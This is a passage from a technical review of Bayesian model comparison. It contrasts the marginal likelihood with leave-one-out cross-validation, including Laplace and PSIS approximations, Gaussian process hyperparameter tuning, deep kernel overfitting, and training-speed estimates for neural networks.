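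Lotfi and colleagues show how the Laplace approximation fails in a model with one parameter. Each observation is Gaussian with mean $\sin(w)$ and variance 1, and $w$ has a uniform prior between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The sine repeats every $2\pi$, so the likelihood has two peaks in every period (as long as the sample mean lies between −1 and 1). Widening the prior from $\alpha=\pi$ to $\alpha=10\pi$ increases the number of peaks from 2 to 20 and reduces the prior density at each peak to a tenth, so the true marginal likelihood is unchanged. The Laplace approximation is computed around only one peak, so its estimate falls to a tenth of its previous value.

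Forecasts in this model depend on $w$ only through its sine, so the two priors also give identical forecasts and leave-one-out scores. The true Bayes factor is 1, but Laplace's approximation gives 10 to 1. An analyst who relied on it could easily mistake its disagreement with the leave-one-out scores for Lindley's paradox.

Approximating around a single setting of the weights also penalises models for their number of parameters. Swapping hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, and with tanh units so does flipping the sign of all of one unit's incoming and outgoing weights. One hidden layer of 100 tanh units therefore has $100!\times2^{100}$ equivalent settings. If they are well separated, an approximation around one of them underestimates the log marginal likelihood by about 433 nats. For 200 units the shortfall is about 1,002 nats, so symmetry alone puts the wider network at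 a disadvantage of about 569 nats.

The Laplace approximation also depends on which parameterization the analyst chooses, but the true marginal likelihood does not. For the coin with unknown bias and the data head, head, tail, the true value is 1/12, or 0.083. Laplace gives 0.101 if the parameter is the probability of heads and 0.079 if it is the log-odds. The resulting Bayes factors for the fair coin are 1.24 and 1.58 respectively, against a true value of 1.5.

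In a network with a million parameters, the curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so software keeps only part of it, such as the diagonal, the directions of largest curvature or the last layer. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, fitted a small network to a noisy sine curve and tuned it by gradient descent on the Laplace marginal likelihood. Its forecast loss ranged from 0.48 to 2.24 depending on which part of the matrix they kept.

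The Laplace approximation is much more accurate where its Gaussian fits well. For hierarchical models, the integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) applies a Gaussian only to the many latent effects and integrates numerically over the few hyperparameters. In *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation*, López-Gómez, Gómez-Rubio and García-Donato (2026) use INLA's marginal likelihoods to guide a random search through large sets of models, such as the $2^p$ subsets of $p$ predictors. They fit each model only once, the first time the search proposes it. They rely on an earlier study by Hubin and Storvik, which found INLA's estimates accurate enough.

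### A whole function of the hyperparameters

Tuning a prior requires the marginal likelihood $p(D\mid\lambda)$ at many values of the hyperparameters $\lambda$, and estimating it separately at each value is inefficient. In *Functional Estimation of the Marginal Likelihood*, Papaspiliopoulos, Stumpf-Fétizon and Weare (2026) estimate the whole function from posterior draws at a grid of values $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_L$.

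Take a draw $\theta$ from the posterior at $\lambda_i$, and compute likelihood times prior for it at every grid value. Let $F_{ij}$ be the share of the total that belongs to $\lambda_j$, averaged over the draws. With exact averages, the marginal likelihoods $z$ satisfy

$$z_iF_{ij}=z_jF_{ji},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_iF_{ij},$$

and solving these linear equations gives $z$ up to a constant. The shares lie between 0 and 1, so no draw can dominate, and grid values that don't overlap are still connected through those in between. With only two grid values, this is a form of bridge sampling. The step that is new extends the right-hand equation to any $\lambda$ off the grid by putting that value's likelihood times prior in the numerator of the share. It needs no further simulation and also gives gradients.

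They tested the method on three problems, each with two hyperparameters and a 17 by 17 grid. The first was a Gaussian process regression on 32 points, whose marginal likelihood has two peaks and an exact formula. With 16 draws per grid point, the estimates varied less than those of a standard sampler with the same simulation effort. A fixed 5 by 5 grid did clearly worse for the same number of draws, so they recommend refining the grid before adding draws. In the largest test, a model of customers' product ratings with about 20,000 parameters, one draw per grid point was enough, and precision improved as the model grew.

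The method works only if there are few hyperparameters and the sampler is good at each grid value. It can tune one family of models, but it cannot by itself compare two unrelated families because it leaves the constant undetermined.

### Leave-one-out from a single posterior sample

Leave-one-out seems to require a new fit for each observation. One posterior sample can replace them all, because the posterior without point $i$ is proportional to the full posterior divided by $p(y_i\mid\theta)$. Giving each draw the weight $1/p(y_i\mid\theta_s)$ therefore removes the point, and the score becomes

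$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})\approx\left[\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}\right]^{-1}.$$

This is also a harmonic mean, but of one point's likelihood instead of the whole data set's, which makes it less unstable, as *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models* (2014) notes. It can still fail if a few draws make $y_i$ very unlikely, because those draws get enormous weights. This typically happens when $y_i$ is an influential observation, one that moved the posterior a long way.

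The weights used to estimate a leave-one-out forecast from posterior draws can have infinite variance even with three coin tosses. With two heads, one tail and a uniform prior on the probability of heads $\theta$, the posterior is $12\,\theta^2(1-\theta)$. The weight for the tail is $1/(1-\theta)$. Its posterior mean is 4, which gives the correct forecast of 1/4, but the mean of its square is infinite, so its variance is too. The weight for either head, $1/\theta$, has variance 2. The tail's weight has infinite variance in any sequence with exactly one tail, however many heads it contains.

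*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a method, PSIS, for stabilising the large weights. PSIS fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (190 out of 4,000 draws) and replaces each with the value the fitted distribution predicts for its rank. No smoothed weight may exceed the largest raw one. Capping the weights also gives a finite variance, but with more bias.

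The fitted shape, $\hat k$, is also a diagnostic for the estimate. Below 0.5 the variance of the raw weights is finite. From 0.5 to about 0.7 the variance is infinite, but the smoothed estimate remains usable. Above 0.7 the estimate is unreliable, and at 1 or more the weights have no finite mean. In the coin example the theoretical value is 1/3 for a head and 1/2 for the tail, compared with 2/3 for the harmonic mean estimate of the whole marginal likelihood. For a point with $\hat k$ above 0.7, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* advises refitting the model without that point, using k-fold cross-validation, or choosing a more robust model.

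### The cross-validation bridge

Vehtari and Bockting show that refitting the model without each point, the usual standard for judging the shortcuts, can also be wrong. Refitting averages $p(y_i\mid\theta)$ over draws from the posterior without the point, and if the point is an outlier, a few rare draws again determine the average. The logarithm of a noisy average is also too low on average, by about half its squared standard error. PSIS takes minus the logarithm of an average, so its bias goes the other way, which is why the two errors for the cockroach model had opposite signs.

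They get a better reference value from the first step of Porta Mana's derivation,

$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{p(y_{1:n})}{p(y_{-i})} .$$

The forecast is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods, and bridge sampling can estimate a ratio directly from draws from the two posteriors. Write $\ell=p(y_i\mid\theta)$ and $r$ for the unknown ratio. With equal numbers of effective draws, the estimate solves

$$r=\frac{\text{average of }\ell/(\ell+r)\text{ over draws without point }i}{\text{average of }1/(\ell+r)\text{ over draws from the full posterior}} .$$

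Every term is bounded. Estimating the ratio directly cancels most of the error, whereas estimating the two marginal likelihoods separately would add their errors. The method needs the two posteriors to overlap, so if the typical $\log\ell$ differs between them by more than 50 nats, it shifts one set of draws towards the other before bridging.

The experiments cover 37 combinations of model and data set, of which 19 leave out single observations and 18 leave out whole groups. Each method ran 100 times with 4,000 draws per run. For 21 of the 24 basic models, the reference value is the average of 100 runs of bridge sampling with 16,000 draws each. Bridge sampling was not accurate enough for the other three, so their reference values came from other methods.

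- Refitting was accurate for most models that fitted their data and had no extremely influential group. It was 78 nats too low for one model with an outlier. With 316 groups to leave out it was 5 nats too low, because many tiny errors added up. For two data sets with up to 120 observations per group, it was about 48 nats too low.
- PSIS was accurate when every $\hat k$ was at most 0.7. Above that it was usually too high, once by 249 nats, and quadrupling the number of draws rarely helped.
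- Moment matching, which shifts the draws to repair bad weights, often lowered $\hat k$ without improving the estimate.
- Mixture importance sampling draws once from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors. Its error was below 1 nat in 18 of 35 cases, against 14 for PSIS. A new version that gives each left-out point an equal share of the mixture reduced the error in 27 of 36 cases.

Many of these cases were chosen because they were difficult, so the proportions are a poor guide to everyday use. The problem can be a bad model rather than the method. For the cockroach data, every method came within about 1 nat of the reference under a negative-binomial model, which allows more variation than the Poisson.

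### Estimating the cumulative score

The cumulative cross-validation score, which drops the predictions made from little data, needs both kinds of calculation. Fong and Holmes draw $T$ random splits, take $B$ posterior draws from each training set, and compute

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left\{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p\big(\text{held-out }P\text{ points}\mid\theta_b^{(t)}\big)\right\}.$$

The estimate is biased because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. More draws per split reduce this bias, but more splits do not. The bias is worst when the training set is small, since the training posterior is then much wider than the final one. With ten well-determined parameters and training data that agree with the rest, reducing the error in the inner average to 10% takes about 320 draws when training on half the data and about 400,000 when training on a tenth. Both are far below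 the $10^{29}$ in the table, because starting from a partly trained posterior avoids most of the difficulty of sampling from the prior.

The choice of splits also adds noise. In the polynomial example, where the inner average has a formula, Fong and Holmes used a million splits per run and report standard errors of at most 0.002 for $P=90$ and 0.023 for $P=10$. They propose the median or trimmed mean to reduce the effect of unlucky splits, but the equality with the sum of leave-p-out scores holds only for the mean.

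### Checks to run before believing a disagreement

Several checks on the marginal likelihood cost little:

- Repeat the calculation with a new random seed, and compare the spread with the difference between the models.
- Make the prior ten times wider on one parameter that the data determine well. The log marginal likelihood should fall by about 2.3 and the leave-one-out score should hardly move. The harmonic mean estimator fails this test.
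- Compute $p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)/p(\theta\mid D)$ at several parameter values. By Bayes's theorem the answer is the same everywhere, and *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package, treats the spread as a measure of error. For the coin, the Laplace posterior gives 0.103 at $\theta=0.5$ and 0.080 at $\theta=0.9$. The values should be far apart, because in the sine example every value near the one peak would agree on the same wrong answer.
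- Estimate $p(y_{1:n})$ and $p(y_{-i})$ separately for one observation and compare their ratio with its leave-one-out forecast. The two are equal in theory, so a gap larger than the sampling error means that one of the calculations is wrong.

For the leave-one-out score, Vehtari and Bockting recommend starting with PSIS and stopping if every $\hat k$ is at most 0.7 and the predicted error of the total is below 1 nat. If only a few points fail, moment matching can check the estimate. The next steps are balanced mixture sampling, then integrating out group-specific parameters, and finally refitting together with the bridge. The 1-nat limit is their own choice, and an analyst can accept a larger error when the models differ by 20 nats than when they differ by 2.

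Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they share no approximation. For the data set with 316 groups, Vehtari and Bockting used a plain Laplace approximation to integrate out the group parameters. PSIS and mixture sampling then agreed, and PSIS passed all its checks, but both estimates were 22 nats too low.

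## Gaussian processes: comparing the two exactly in a flexible model

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariances come from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

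The amplitude $\sigma^2$ sets how large the function's values tend to be, and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly they change. Two values one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and two values three length-scales apart have a correlation of 0.01. Conditioning on the observed values gives a mean and a variance at every new input. The fitted curve can become as detailed as needed to fit the data, but the analyst still has to choose the kernel and its hyperparameters.

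In Gaussian process regression with Gaussian noise, the marginal likelihood and the leave-one-out (LOO) score both have exact formulas, so any disagreement between them is real and not a result of the estimation errors described in the previous section. Numerical errors can still be a problem. In *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) needed up to 1,408 bits of precision for experiments with at most 100 points, because the covariance matrix of a Gaussian kernel is so close to singular.

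### Both scores from one matrix inverse

Let $K$ be the covariance matrix of the $n$ observations, with any noise variance added to its diagonal, and let $P=K^{-1}$. With a prior mean of zero,

$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\,y^\top P\,y-\tfrac12\log\det K-\tfrac n2\log2\pi .$$

The first term measures fit. The determinant term penalises models that spread their probability over many possible data sets.

The LOO forecasts come from the same inverse. As a function of $y_i$ alone, the exponent of the joint density is $-\tfrac12P_{ii}y_i^2-y_i\sum_{j\ne i}P_{ij}y_j$, and completing the square gives a Gaussian forecast with

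$$\text{variance}=\frac1{P_{ii}},\qquad \text{mean}=y_i-\frac{[Py]_i}{P_{ii}} .$$

*A general framework for modeling Gaussian process with qualitative and quantitative factors* (2026) credits these formulas to Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook. Sundararajan and Keerthi proposed tuning hyperparameters by the LOO log score in 2001. Inverting $K$ takes about $n^3$ operations, so for 1,000 points the formulas need about a thousandth of the computation required to refit the model without each point in turn.

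Take two points with variance 1, correlation 0.8 and observed values 1 and 0. There are only four forecasts to score.

| Forecast | Mean | Variance | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value 1, from no data | 0 | 1 | −1.419 |
| The value 0, from no data | 0 | 1 | −0.919 |
| The value 1, given the 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −1.797 |
| The value 0, given the 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | −1.297 |

The LOO total is $-1.797-1.297=-3.094$, so the LOO score is −1.547 per point. The leave-2-out score is the average log score of the two forecasts made from no data, −1.169. The two scores sum to −2.716. With $y^\top Py=2.778$ and $\det K=0.36$, the direct formula also gives $\log p(y)=-1.389+0.511-1.838=-2.716$.

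The identity also holds separately for the two parts of the formula. Pramanick and Karvonen include a proof that $\det K$ is the product of the one-step forecast variances, here $1\times0.36$, and that a point's LOO variance is the determinant for all the data divided by the determinant without that point. The other part, $y^\top Py$, is the sum of the squared one-step errors, each divided by its variance. Removing a point lowers this sum by the point's squared LOO error divided by its LOO variance.

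With two points and fixed variances, the marginal likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) always choose the same correlation, because the LOO total is $2\log p(y_1,y_2)-\log p(y_1)-\log p(y_2)$ and only the joint term depends on the correlation. If we instead fix the correlation and vary the amplitude, the two criteria can choose different amplitudes.

### Choosing the amplitude

Multiplying the whole kernel by $\sigma^2$ leaves the predicted means unchanged and multiplies the predictive variances by $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2$ controls only how confident the forecasts are. The marginal likelihood is highest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared one-step error, with each squared error divided by its predictive variance under the original kernel. For the two points this is $(1+1.778)/2=1.389$. The LOO estimate is the same average over the LOO errors, $(2.778+1.778)/2=2.278$.

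The LOO estimate is higher in this example because it counts the surprising gap between the two values twice. The two LOO errors are 1 and −0.8, and their correlation under the model is −0.8. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) shows that accounting for these correlations makes the LOO estimate equal the maximum-likelihood estimate. Here, the correction lowers the estimate from 2.278 to 1.389.

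If the kernel is right, LOO loses information by ignoring the correlations between its errors. For Brownian motion, a jagged random path with the kernel $\min(x,x')$, observed on an even grid, neighbouring LOO errors have a correlation of −0.5. This makes the variance of the LOO estimate about 50% higher than that of the maximum-likelihood estimate, so LOO needs about 50% more points for the same precision.

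If the kernel is wrong, LOO can do better than marginal likelihood. Bachoc reached this conclusion in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (2013) from exact finite-sample formulas for the amplitude and numerical experiments with several kinds of misspecification. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues quantified the advantage in one case in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2023). They fitted the Brownian-motion kernel to noise-free values of a function that could be rougher or smoother than Brownian motion, and asked whether the forecast intervals narrowed at the same rate as the actual errors shrank.

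A rough scaling argument explains their result. Let $h$ be the gap between neighbouring points and $s$ the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of derivatives it has, with $s=\tfrac12$ for Brownian motion. For $s$ up to 2, the error of interpolating between two points is about $h^s$, and the model's variance there is about $\sigma^2h$. The model's intervals therefore shrink at the same rate as the errors only if $\sigma^2$ scales like $h^{2s-1}$.

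- The marginal likelihood uses one-step forecasts, which for this kernel simply repeat the last value. On any function with a slope, the error is about $h$, however smooth the function is. The estimate of $\sigma^2$ cannot shrink faster than $h^2/h=h$, which is fast enough only for $s\le1$.
- LOO interpolates between both neighbours, so its errors shrink like $h^s$ everywhere except at the last point, which has a neighbour on one side only. That one point adds about $h^2$ to the average, which is fast enough for $s\le\tfrac32$.

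Naslidnyk and colleagues prove these limits. They also propose interior cross-validation, which leaves out the edge terms and extends the range further. In one of their examples, with $s=\tfrac32$, maximum likelihood gives $\sigma^2=0.067$ and LOO gives 0.019, so the maximum-likelihood intervals are 1.9 times as wide as the LOO intervals, which is wider than necessary. The theorems cover a single kernel in one dimension with only the amplitude free, and in that setting the choice of criterion does not affect the predicted curve.

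### Choosing the length-scale

The length-scale does change the curve, and the theory shows less difference between the criteria for this parameter. Pramanick and Karvonen study noise-free observations of a fixed function on the interval from −1 to 1. When the function was a sum of Gaussian bumps, the maximum likelihood and LOO estimates both approached $\sqrt2$ times the width of the narrowest bump as the number of points rose from 10 to 100. Their proven lower limit for LOO is a quarter of the one for maximum likelihood, but the experiments suggest that this gap comes from the proof technique.

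If a function's high frequencies fade out faster than any Gaussian kernel implies, both estimates grow without limit as data accumulate. The proven minimum growth rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$ for functions with no frequencies above some cut-off, and slower for functions whose high frequencies fade out gradually. Even the faster rate is very slow, since going from 100 points to 10,000 raises $\sqrt{\log n}$ by only 41%.

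*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) finds that LOO is ill-posed for noise-free interpolation too. If there are two data points and both observed values are 1, raising their correlation towards 1 increases the marginal likelihood and the LOO score without limit. The best length-scale is infinite, and the tuned model predicts a flat function with no uncertainty. Changing one value to 0.99 makes the best length-scale finite.

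### Benchmarks with all the hyperparameters free

In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) trained Gaussian processes by both criteria on standard engineering test functions with 4 to 80 inputs. They used 5 or 20 training points per input, two noise levels and ten repetitions, and tested each model on 5,000 new points.

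With 5 training points per input dimension, LOO training gave the worst uncertainty estimates of any method on nearly every function. Its intervals were too narrow, so they missed the true values too often. On an 80-dimensional problem, its results were so bad that they were left off the plot. With more data, LOO training gave the best model of all on the Ackley function, a bumpy test surface, using 400 points in 20 dimensions and 800 points in 40. It also took longer than marginal likelihood training with the same kernel.

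The optimiser mattered as much as the criterion. On one function, the widely used package GPyTorch with its default settings often predicted little more than the average of the data. The paper's own software also maximises the marginal likelihood, but it avoided this problem by rescaling the hyperparameters and starting from the best of 16 initial guesses. A comparison of criteria that relies on a single optimisation run may therefore reflect the optimiser rather than the criteria.

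They also tested whether the maximised marginal likelihood can be used to choose between kernels. For regression, the model with the highest value was the best or nearly the best on test data. For classification, the ranking by marginal likelihood matched the ranking by test performance on only one of four data sets. On a data set of faults in steel plates, the roughest kernel had the worst marginal likelihood but the best-calibrated probabilities and, by a small margin, the highest accuracy. Their classifier turns the labels into numerical targets and runs a regression on them, so its marginal likelihood is computed for those targets and not for the labels, which may explain part of the mismatch.

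Structure in the data can be another reason not to use the marginal likelihood. *A data-driven prediction for the primordial deuterium abundance* (2026) combines measurements from several nuclear-physics experiments, and maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit those that report very small uncertainties. The analysis instead leaves out one whole experiment at a time and scores its points jointly, given the data from the others, so each experiment contributes one term to the score.

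### Overfitting with many hyperparameters

A model with thousands of hyperparameters can overfit the marginal likelihood, just as an ordinary model can overfit the likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues replaced the constant prior mean of a Gaussian process with a small neural network and tuned the network's weights on the marginal likelihood. The network fitted the training points, but the forecasts outside their range were wrong and overconfident. The determinant in the log marginal likelihood does not depend on the prior mean, so nothing in the formula penalises a complicated one. In the two-point example, a prior mean that equals the data raises the log marginal likelihood from −2.716 to −1.327, and shrinking the amplitude then raises it without limit.

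Deep kernel learning puts the network inside the kernel instead. The network transforms the inputs, and the kernel measures distances between the transformed inputs, so the weights do affect the determinant. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk argued in 2021 that this is not enough protection. Write the covariance, noise included, as $K=\sigma^2\hat K$. At the best amplitude,

$$\hat\sigma^2=\tfrac1n\,y^\top\hat K^{-1}y ,$$

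the fit term equals $-n/2$ whatever the weights are. What remains is

$$-\tfrac n2\log\hat\sigma^2-\tfrac12\log\det\hat K .$$

They conclude that the main way to raise the marginal likelihood is to correlate the training points as much as possible, which shrinks the determinant of the covariance matrix.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced deep kernel learning in 2016, dispute this in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They point out that $\hat\sigma^2$ depends on the kernel, so the marginal likelihood still includes a measure of fit. If the argument were right, they say, ordinary Gaussian kernels would also learn huge length-scales and fit nearly straight lines, which they do not. For the values 1 and 0, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 adds 0.51 to the log marginal likelihood through the determinant, but it also raises the best amplitude from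 0.5 to 1.389, which subtracts 1.02. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher with no correlation.

This answers the algebra, but the danger remains because fitting a flexible kernel can change which points are correlated. Suppose four observations are 1, 1, −1 and −1, assigned by coin tosses independently of the inputs. A network that can move the inputs anywhere can place the two 1s close together and the two −1s close together, with the pairs far apart. With a correlation of 0.99 within pairs and none between them, the maximised log marginal likelihood is 5.3 higher than with four uncorrelated points, a factor of about 200. The fit improves and the determinant shrinks at the same time. An ordinary kernel cannot do this unless the inputs with equal observations are already close together.

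LOO would not prevent this kind of overfitting. Its maximised total rises by 18.4 in the same example, because each point's value can be predicted from its partner's. The conditional marginal likelihood does not prevent it either, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, because tuning on it still means fitting the held-out points. Tuning by gradient also loses the PAC-Bayes guarantee.

### Length-scales that come out too long

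With few observations, maximising the marginal likelihood can also produce a curve that is too smooth. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4, at inputs 1 to 150, and re-estimated the length-scale from the first $n$ points of each. The estimates were too long on average, especially below about 20 points, but the bias disappeared with more data. They attribute the bias to ignoring uncertainty in the length-scale. A few neighbouring points often have similar values by chance, and the single best estimate is then too long, as with the two equal values above. The conditional marginal likelihood gave almost the same estimates, so it does not correct the bias.

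It can repair another kind of underfitting, which arises when a hyperparameter that leads to good forecasts also makes the first few forecasts poor. The example uses the rational quadratic kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\left(1+\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\alpha\ell^2}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

in which a small $\alpha$ keeps distant points strongly correlated. At ten length-scales the correlation is 0.99 for $\alpha=0.001$ and 0.22 for $\alpha=0.3$. They generated 50 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and then fitted the model with the noise fixed at 0.2.

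The marginal likelihood was highest near $\alpha=0$, where the test log-likelihood was lowest. The nearly constant model predicts better up to about 15 points, and those early gains determine which model has the higher marginal likelihood, even though $\alpha=0.3$ predicts better from about 50 points on. Scoring the last 5 points given the first 45, averaged over 20 orderings, tracked the test log-likelihood much more closely. With the correct noise level, both criteria were adequate, although both selected a somewhat smaller $\alpha$ than the test log-likelihood did.

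### Deep kernels tuned on the conditional marginal likelihood

For a Gaussian process, the log conditional marginal likelihood is the difference between two exact log marginal likelihoods, so an analyst can maximise it by gradient ascent, just as with the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues did this for deep kernels on regression data sets from the public UCI repository. The neural network in the kernel had two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs. With ten inputs, such a network has 3,202 weights and biases, while the training sets had 100 to 700 points.

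They conditioned on 90% of the training data and scored the other 10%. When training data were scarce, this gave lower test error than the full marginal likelihood, and the gap closed as the training set grew. Conditioning on a larger share generally worked better, though results did not depend strongly on the exact share.

They also repeated two transfer experiments, in which a deep kernel learns from one set of tasks and is then tested on related new ones. In one, the model estimates the angle of a head from photographs of people who were not in the training set. In the other, it trains on Omniglot and is tested on EMNIST, both collections of handwritten characters.

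| Task and kernel | Full marginal likelihood | Conditional marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, Gaussian (squared error) | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.066 ± 0.08 |
| Head pose, spectral (squared error) | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.05 |
| Characters, cosine (accuracy, %) | 73.06 ± 2.36 | 75.34 ± 0.35 |
| Characters, normalised cosine (accuracy, %) | 75.06 ± 1.10 | 76.03 ± 0.57 |
| Characters, linear (accuracy, %) | 75.97 ± 0.70 | 75.64 ± 0.38 |

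The conditional version does better than the full marginal likelihood in four of the five rows and slightly worse with the linear kernel, although the paper says it consistently does better. The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors over ten random initialisations. If that is right, none of the differences exceeds one standard error of the difference. If the figures are really standard deviations across the ten runs, the four gains are between about 1.5 and 3 standard errors. Either way, the transfer results are suggestive but not strong evidence.

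Later work has mostly looked for other ways to keep deep kernels from overfitting. *DKL-KAN* (2024) describes amortised variational deep kernel learning, in which the network also produces the distributions over a set of summary points. This reduces overfitting by smoothing the predictions locally. Wilson and colleagues list simpler options, such as training the network and then freezing it, penalising large weights, or averaging over the hyperparameters, which takes a lot of computation. They expect the best choice to depend on the architecture and the application.

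### The case for the marginal likelihood

Despite these failures, the marginal likelihood remains the standard way to tune a Gaussian process, largely because it is so convenient to optimise. Its gradient is exact. For any hyperparameter $\theta$,

$$\frac{\partial\log p(y)}{\partial\theta}=\tfrac12\,y^\top P\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial\theta}\,P\,y-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\left(P\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

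and one inverse $P$ serves all the hyperparameters at once. A grid search against a validation set, with ten values for each of 20 length-scales, would require $10^{20}$ fits. The LOO score of a Gaussian process is differentiable too, so this is an advantage over ordinary validation more than over LOO.

The marginal likelihood also doesn't require the analyst to set any data aside, which matters most when there are few observations. Maximizing the fit term alone would lead to a very short length-scale, but the determinant term counteracts this, so the analyst can compute both the fit and the penalty from the same training points.

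Lotfi and colleagues also stress that the marginal likelihood is good for learning constraints. If the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace plus noise, maximum likelihood always selects the largest available dimension, while the marginal likelihood recovers the true one as data accumulate. Other researchers have also used it to learn symmetries, such as whether rotating an image should change its label.

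They also say that it works much better than standard cross-validation for learning kernels. For LOO, Johnson and colleagues' results with few data points support this claim, but their Ackley results and the work on misspecified kernels do not. An analyst using a Gaussian process can feasibly compute both scores, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to suspect the kernel or the noise model.

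## Neural networks: does the marginal likelihood predict test performance?

For a Gaussian process, one matrix inverse gives both the marginal likelihood and the leave-one-out (LOO) score. Neither can feasibly be computed exactly for a neural network. LOO on 50,000 images would take 50,000 training runs, and the marginal likelihood is an integral over what may be millions of weights. Researchers therefore train a set of networks, estimate each one's marginal likelihood from the training data, and check whether the networks with higher estimates do better on test data. Results since 1992 conflict, and much of the conflict comes from the prior on the weights.

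### MacKay's small networks

In 1992, David MacKay used the marginal likelihood to set the weight decay of small networks. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training, and it amounts to a Gaussian prior on the weights. The prior precision $\lambda$, the inverse variance of that prior, sets the strength of the penalty. Under the Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the trained weights $w$, the log marginal likelihood is

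$$\log p(D\mid w)-\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\log\frac{\lambda}{h_i+\lambda},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $h_i$ measures how sharply the data determine the $i$-th direction in weight space. Treating the $h_i$ as fixed, the best precision satisfies

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\qquad \gamma=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}.$$

The quantity $\gamma$ counts the directions that the data determine. Direction $i$ adds almost 1 to $\gamma$ if $h_i$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and almost 0 if $h_i$ is much smaller.

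According to Lotfi and colleagues, MacKay found only a weak correlation between the marginal likelihood and test performance when all the weights shared one precision. Giving each layer its own precision improved both the marginal likelihood and the test performance. MacKay took the weak correlation as a sign that the model needed rebuilding.

Sharing one precision across layers can distort a ranking by marginal likelihood. Suppose two layers have 100 well-determined weights each, with a typical size of 1 in one layer and 0.1 in the other. The best separate precisions are 1 and 100. The best shared precision is 1.98, which is far too low for the layer with small weights and reduces the log marginal likelihood by about 162 nats, though the predictions may be no worse. Ranking by marginal likelihood would then penalize any network whose layers differ in scale, however well it predicts.

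Lotfi and colleagues accept the finding but think MacKay's advice is risky. Someone who keeps revising the models until the marginal likelihood improves searches a larger and larger set of priors and may end up with one that fits only the training data.

### Training speed as an estimate of the marginal likelihood

Interest in the question revived around 2020, when Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, proposed estimating the marginal likelihood from how fast a model learns. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log scores of one-step forecasts, and each forecast averages over the current posterior. Averaging over a posterior is hard for a network, but a single draw from it is sometimes easy to get. They therefore score each point with a parameter value drawn from the posterior before that point arrives. The expected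 total is

$$\mathcal L(D)=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid y_{1:i-1})}\big[\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]=\log p(D)-\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid y_{1:i-1})\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y_{1:i})\big).$$

The second equality follows from Bayes's theorem, which makes $\log p(y_i\mid\theta)$ equal to the log of the averaged forecast plus the log ratio of the new posterior to the old one. The average of that log ratio over the old posterior is minus the KL divergence. Divergences are never negative, so $\mathcal L(D)$ is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and the gap measures how far the posterior moved over the successive updates.

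For the coin with unknown bias and the tosses head, head, tail, the three terms are −1, −0.5 and −1.83. Their sum is −3.33, while the log marginal likelihood is −2.48, and the divergences of 0.31, 0.09 and 0.45 account for the difference. A fair coin has no parameter to learn, so its bound is exact, at −2.08. Comparing the two bounds gives odds of 3.5 to 1 for the fair coin, but the true Bayes factor is 1.5.

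The bias against models that learn a lot persists in larger samples. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, a forecast from a random posterior draw has an excess log loss of about $d/i$ after $i$ observations, twice that of the averaged forecast. The gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood therefore grows like $\frac d2\log n$, and the bound penalises parameters about twice as heavily as the marginal likelihood does. Lyle and colleagues reduce the gap by averaging the probabilities from several draws before taking the logarithm.

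In linear regression, gradient descent can produce the posterior draws. The procedure draws starting weights from the prior, trains to convergence on the first $i-1$ points, and records the loss on point $i$ before training on it. Matthews and others proved in 2017 that the trained weights are an exact posterior draw in a linear model with more parameters than observations and no noise, and Osband and others extended the result to some cases with noise. Lyle and colleagues use these results to prove that the losses, summed over the points, equal the lower bound on average. The same holds for infinitely wide neural networks under a particular training procedure, because they behave as Gaussian processes.

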